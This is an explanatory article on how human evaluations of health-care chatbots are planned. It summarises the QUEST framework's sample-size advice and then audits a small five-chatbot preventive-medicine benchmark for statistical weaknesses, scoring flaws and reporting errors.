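CHART requires authors to explain their sample size but doesn't recommend one. QUEST, a framework for planning and running human evaluations in health care, recommends one. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, based QUEST on a review of 142 studies. Most of these had raters judge 100 answers or fewer. In studies of answers to patients' questions, the medians were 50 answers and three raters. For tools that support clinical decisions, where errors can directly affect treatment, the median was only two raters. Of the 142 studies, 29% reported blinding their raters and 56% didn't mention blinding.

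The letters of QUEST stand for five principles: the quality of the information, the model's understanding and reasoning, its style of expression, its safety, and users' trust in it. These cover 17 narrower criteria, from which researchers choose the ones that suit their task. One criterion, relevance, requires an answer to address the question "without providing unnecessary or unrelated information", so researchers who choose it can record irrelevant detail there.

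Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 answers and six raters for clinical decision support and patients' questions, and 100 answers and four raters for education. They took the numbers of answers from the 75th percentile of the studies they reviewed, so these numbers reflect what larger studies did, not how many answers a reliable result requires. The number of raters for clinical use isn't entirely clear, because one of the article's two worked examples gives the minimum as seven.

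QUEST also includes rater training and a rule for handling disagreement. If raters disagree too much, researchers revise the instructions, retrain the raters and repeat the evaluation until the raters reach consensus, for example a kappa of at least 0.7. Researchers who do this should also report the kappa from the first round, because they repeated the evaluation until the final kappa was high enough.

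### Auditing a small study

*Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine* (Alshahrani, Alsabaani and colleagues, 2026) compared five chatbots on subjects such as screening, epidemiology and workplace health. Raters scored each answer for accuracy from 0 (completely incorrect) to 2 (completely correct) and for completeness from 1 to 3. The researchers then combined the two into a score out of 100.

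| Chatbot | Fully accurate answers | Answers with top marks for completeness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Opus 4.1) | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 95.0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek (V3.2) | 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 73.3 |
| Perplexity Pro | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 63.3 |
| Gemini (3 Pro) | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 53.3 |

The article, published in October 2026, reports that Claude had the highest overall accuracy and completeness, followed by ChatGPT. It describes these findings as exploratory.

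The study has 75 answers to only 15 questions, three in each of five fields. Each chatbot answered each question once, so the results can't show whether it would do as well a second time.

Two investigators rated all the answers. The investigators had also written the questions and reference answers and checked them in three rounds of review. The article calls the questions "expert-validated", but the experts were the study's authors. If the whole group had overlooked an essential point, neither the reference answer nor the ratings would have revealed it.

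Three questions are far too few to compare fields, because three different ones could easily have put another field first. The article gives epidemiology and biostatistics the highest average for completeness, 2.60 out of 3, with a 95% interval from 2.32 to 2.88. That interval matches a calculation that treats the field's 15 answers as independent, although they concern only three questions.

Claude ranked first, with 14 fully accurate answers out of 15, and ChatGPT second, with 12. Their 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small samples, are about 70% to 99% for Claude and about 55% to 93% for ChatGPT. The intervals overlap widely, but that alone doesn't show whether the chatbots differ in accuracy. Because both answered the same questions, it is better to count the questions on which only one of them was fully accurate.

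The article does not list which questions each chatbot got wrong, but there are only two possibilities. If ChatGPT also fell short on the one question that Claude did, they differed on two questions, both in Claude's favour, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.50. Otherwise they differed on four questions, three of them in Claude's favour, and the p-value is 0.63. In both cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

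Alshahrani and colleagues don't report a test of Claude against ChatGPT, but their statistical model implies the same conclusion. Claude and ChatGPT differed by 0.133 points in accuracy, as did Perplexity and Gemini, for which the article reports a p-value of 0.234. Because every chatbot answered every question, the model gives both comparisons the same standard error and therefore the same p-value. If the true gap were 0.133 points, a study would need roughly 55 to 115 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

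Claude's lead over Gemini is much more secure. The same exact test gives a p-value of either 0.004 or 0.012, depending on whether both models fell short on the same question. For ChatGPT against Gemini, the p-value could range from 0.016 to 0.092, so that comparison depends on the scores for individual questions.

**The combined score.** The published figures fit this formula:

combined score = (50 × accuracy + 50 × (completeness - 1)) / 2

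One step on either scale is therefore worth 25 points. To get 3 for completeness, an answer needs relevant information beyond the essential points. A concise answer that makes every essential point correctly and adds nothing gets 2 for accuracy and 2 for completeness, for a combined score of 75. A longer answer that covers the essential points, adds relevant information and includes a minor error gets 1 for accuracy and 3 for completeness. Its combined score is also 75, because the extra information offsets the error.

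The weighting doesn't affect the ranking, because the chatbots come in the same order on both criteria. But the criteria overlap, since an answer that leaves out an essential point loses marks for both accuracy and completeness, while one that makes a false statement may lose marks only for accuracy. The article's other measure is the share of "benchmark-acceptable" answers, which must be fully accurate and at least adequately complete. It adds no information, because its percentages are identical to those for full accuracy. Claude's first place on every measure is less impressive than it sounds because the measures overlap so much.

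No criterion penalised irrelevant detail. Answer B, with its facts about camping pots and tea, would score 75, the same as a version without them. A generous rater might count the boiling point of water as useful extra information and give the answer 100. The researchers told every chatbot to provide "the most accurate and complete answer", set no length limit and didn't report how long the answers were. Claude's high marks for completeness may therefore partly reflect longer answers. A scale running from too little detail to too much would have helped to show whether the extra material was useful.

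Readers can find some errors with simple arithmetic. No answer scored 0 for accuracy, so Claude's 14 fully accurate answers (2 points each) and one partly accurate answer (1 point) earned 29 points, an average of 5.80 for each field of three questions. The abstract gives 5.67. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 4.00, but the article reports 4.53. The published averages keep the chatbots in the same order but reduce the gap between Claude and Gemini from 1.80 points to 1.14. The statistical model matches the percentages of fully accurate answers, so this problem probably doesn't affect its results.

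A more obvious problem with the agreement figures is that seven of the ten kappas for individual fields lie outside their own 95% intervals. For accuracy in clinical prevention, for example, kappa is 0.737 but the interval runs from 0.81 to 0.95. The article mentions a re-analysis of kappa, so these intervals may be left over from an earlier version. Overall kappa was high, at 0.876 for accuracy and 0.908 for completeness, but until the researchers correct the intervals, readers can't tell how precise the kappa for each field is.

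The raters scored the answers without seeing the chatbots' names. This blinding was worthwhile but incomplete, because the researchers left the answers exactly as the chatbots had written them, and raters might have recognised a familiar layout or citation style. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* blinded its five experts more thoroughly. Before they rated answers about bone stress injuries, the researchers removed reference lists and each model's typical opening and closing phrases.

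### What the study supports

Alshahrani and colleagues also did several things that many small studies don't. They entered every question in a new chat with the same instruction, practised using the scales before scoring, and reported agreement separately for accuracy and completeness. Their main analysis accounted for all five chatbots answering the same questions, though they admit that their original sample-size calculation did not. They also admit that they didn't separately assess invented citations or how dangerous any errors were. They state that the questions, reference answers, chatbot answers and scores are available on Zenodo, a public data archive.

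The strongest version of the main claim that the data support is more specific than the one in the abstract:

> Five chatbots each answered 15 English-language questions about preventive medicine once, and two investigators from the group that wrote the questions rated the answers. Claude Opus 4.1 gave fully accurate answers to 14 questions and Gemini 3 Pro to 5, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 gave 12, which is too close to Claude's 14 to show which of the two is more accurate. The study did not test whether the answers were concise or safe.

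*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis*, another recent study of five chatbots, draws a conclusion this specific. It covers answers to 61 questions collected over five days, limits its conclusion to those answers, and states that the findings do not establish a stable ranking. It still reports the useful result that every chatbot gave some unsafe or potentially misleading content.

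Another team could use the preventive-medicine data to find out which questions Claude and ChatGPT each got wrong, and whether longer answers scored higher for completeness, without collecting new ratings. If two specialists from outside the original study then wrote their own reference answers and scored the same 75 answers, their scores would show how much the ranking depends on the original investigators.
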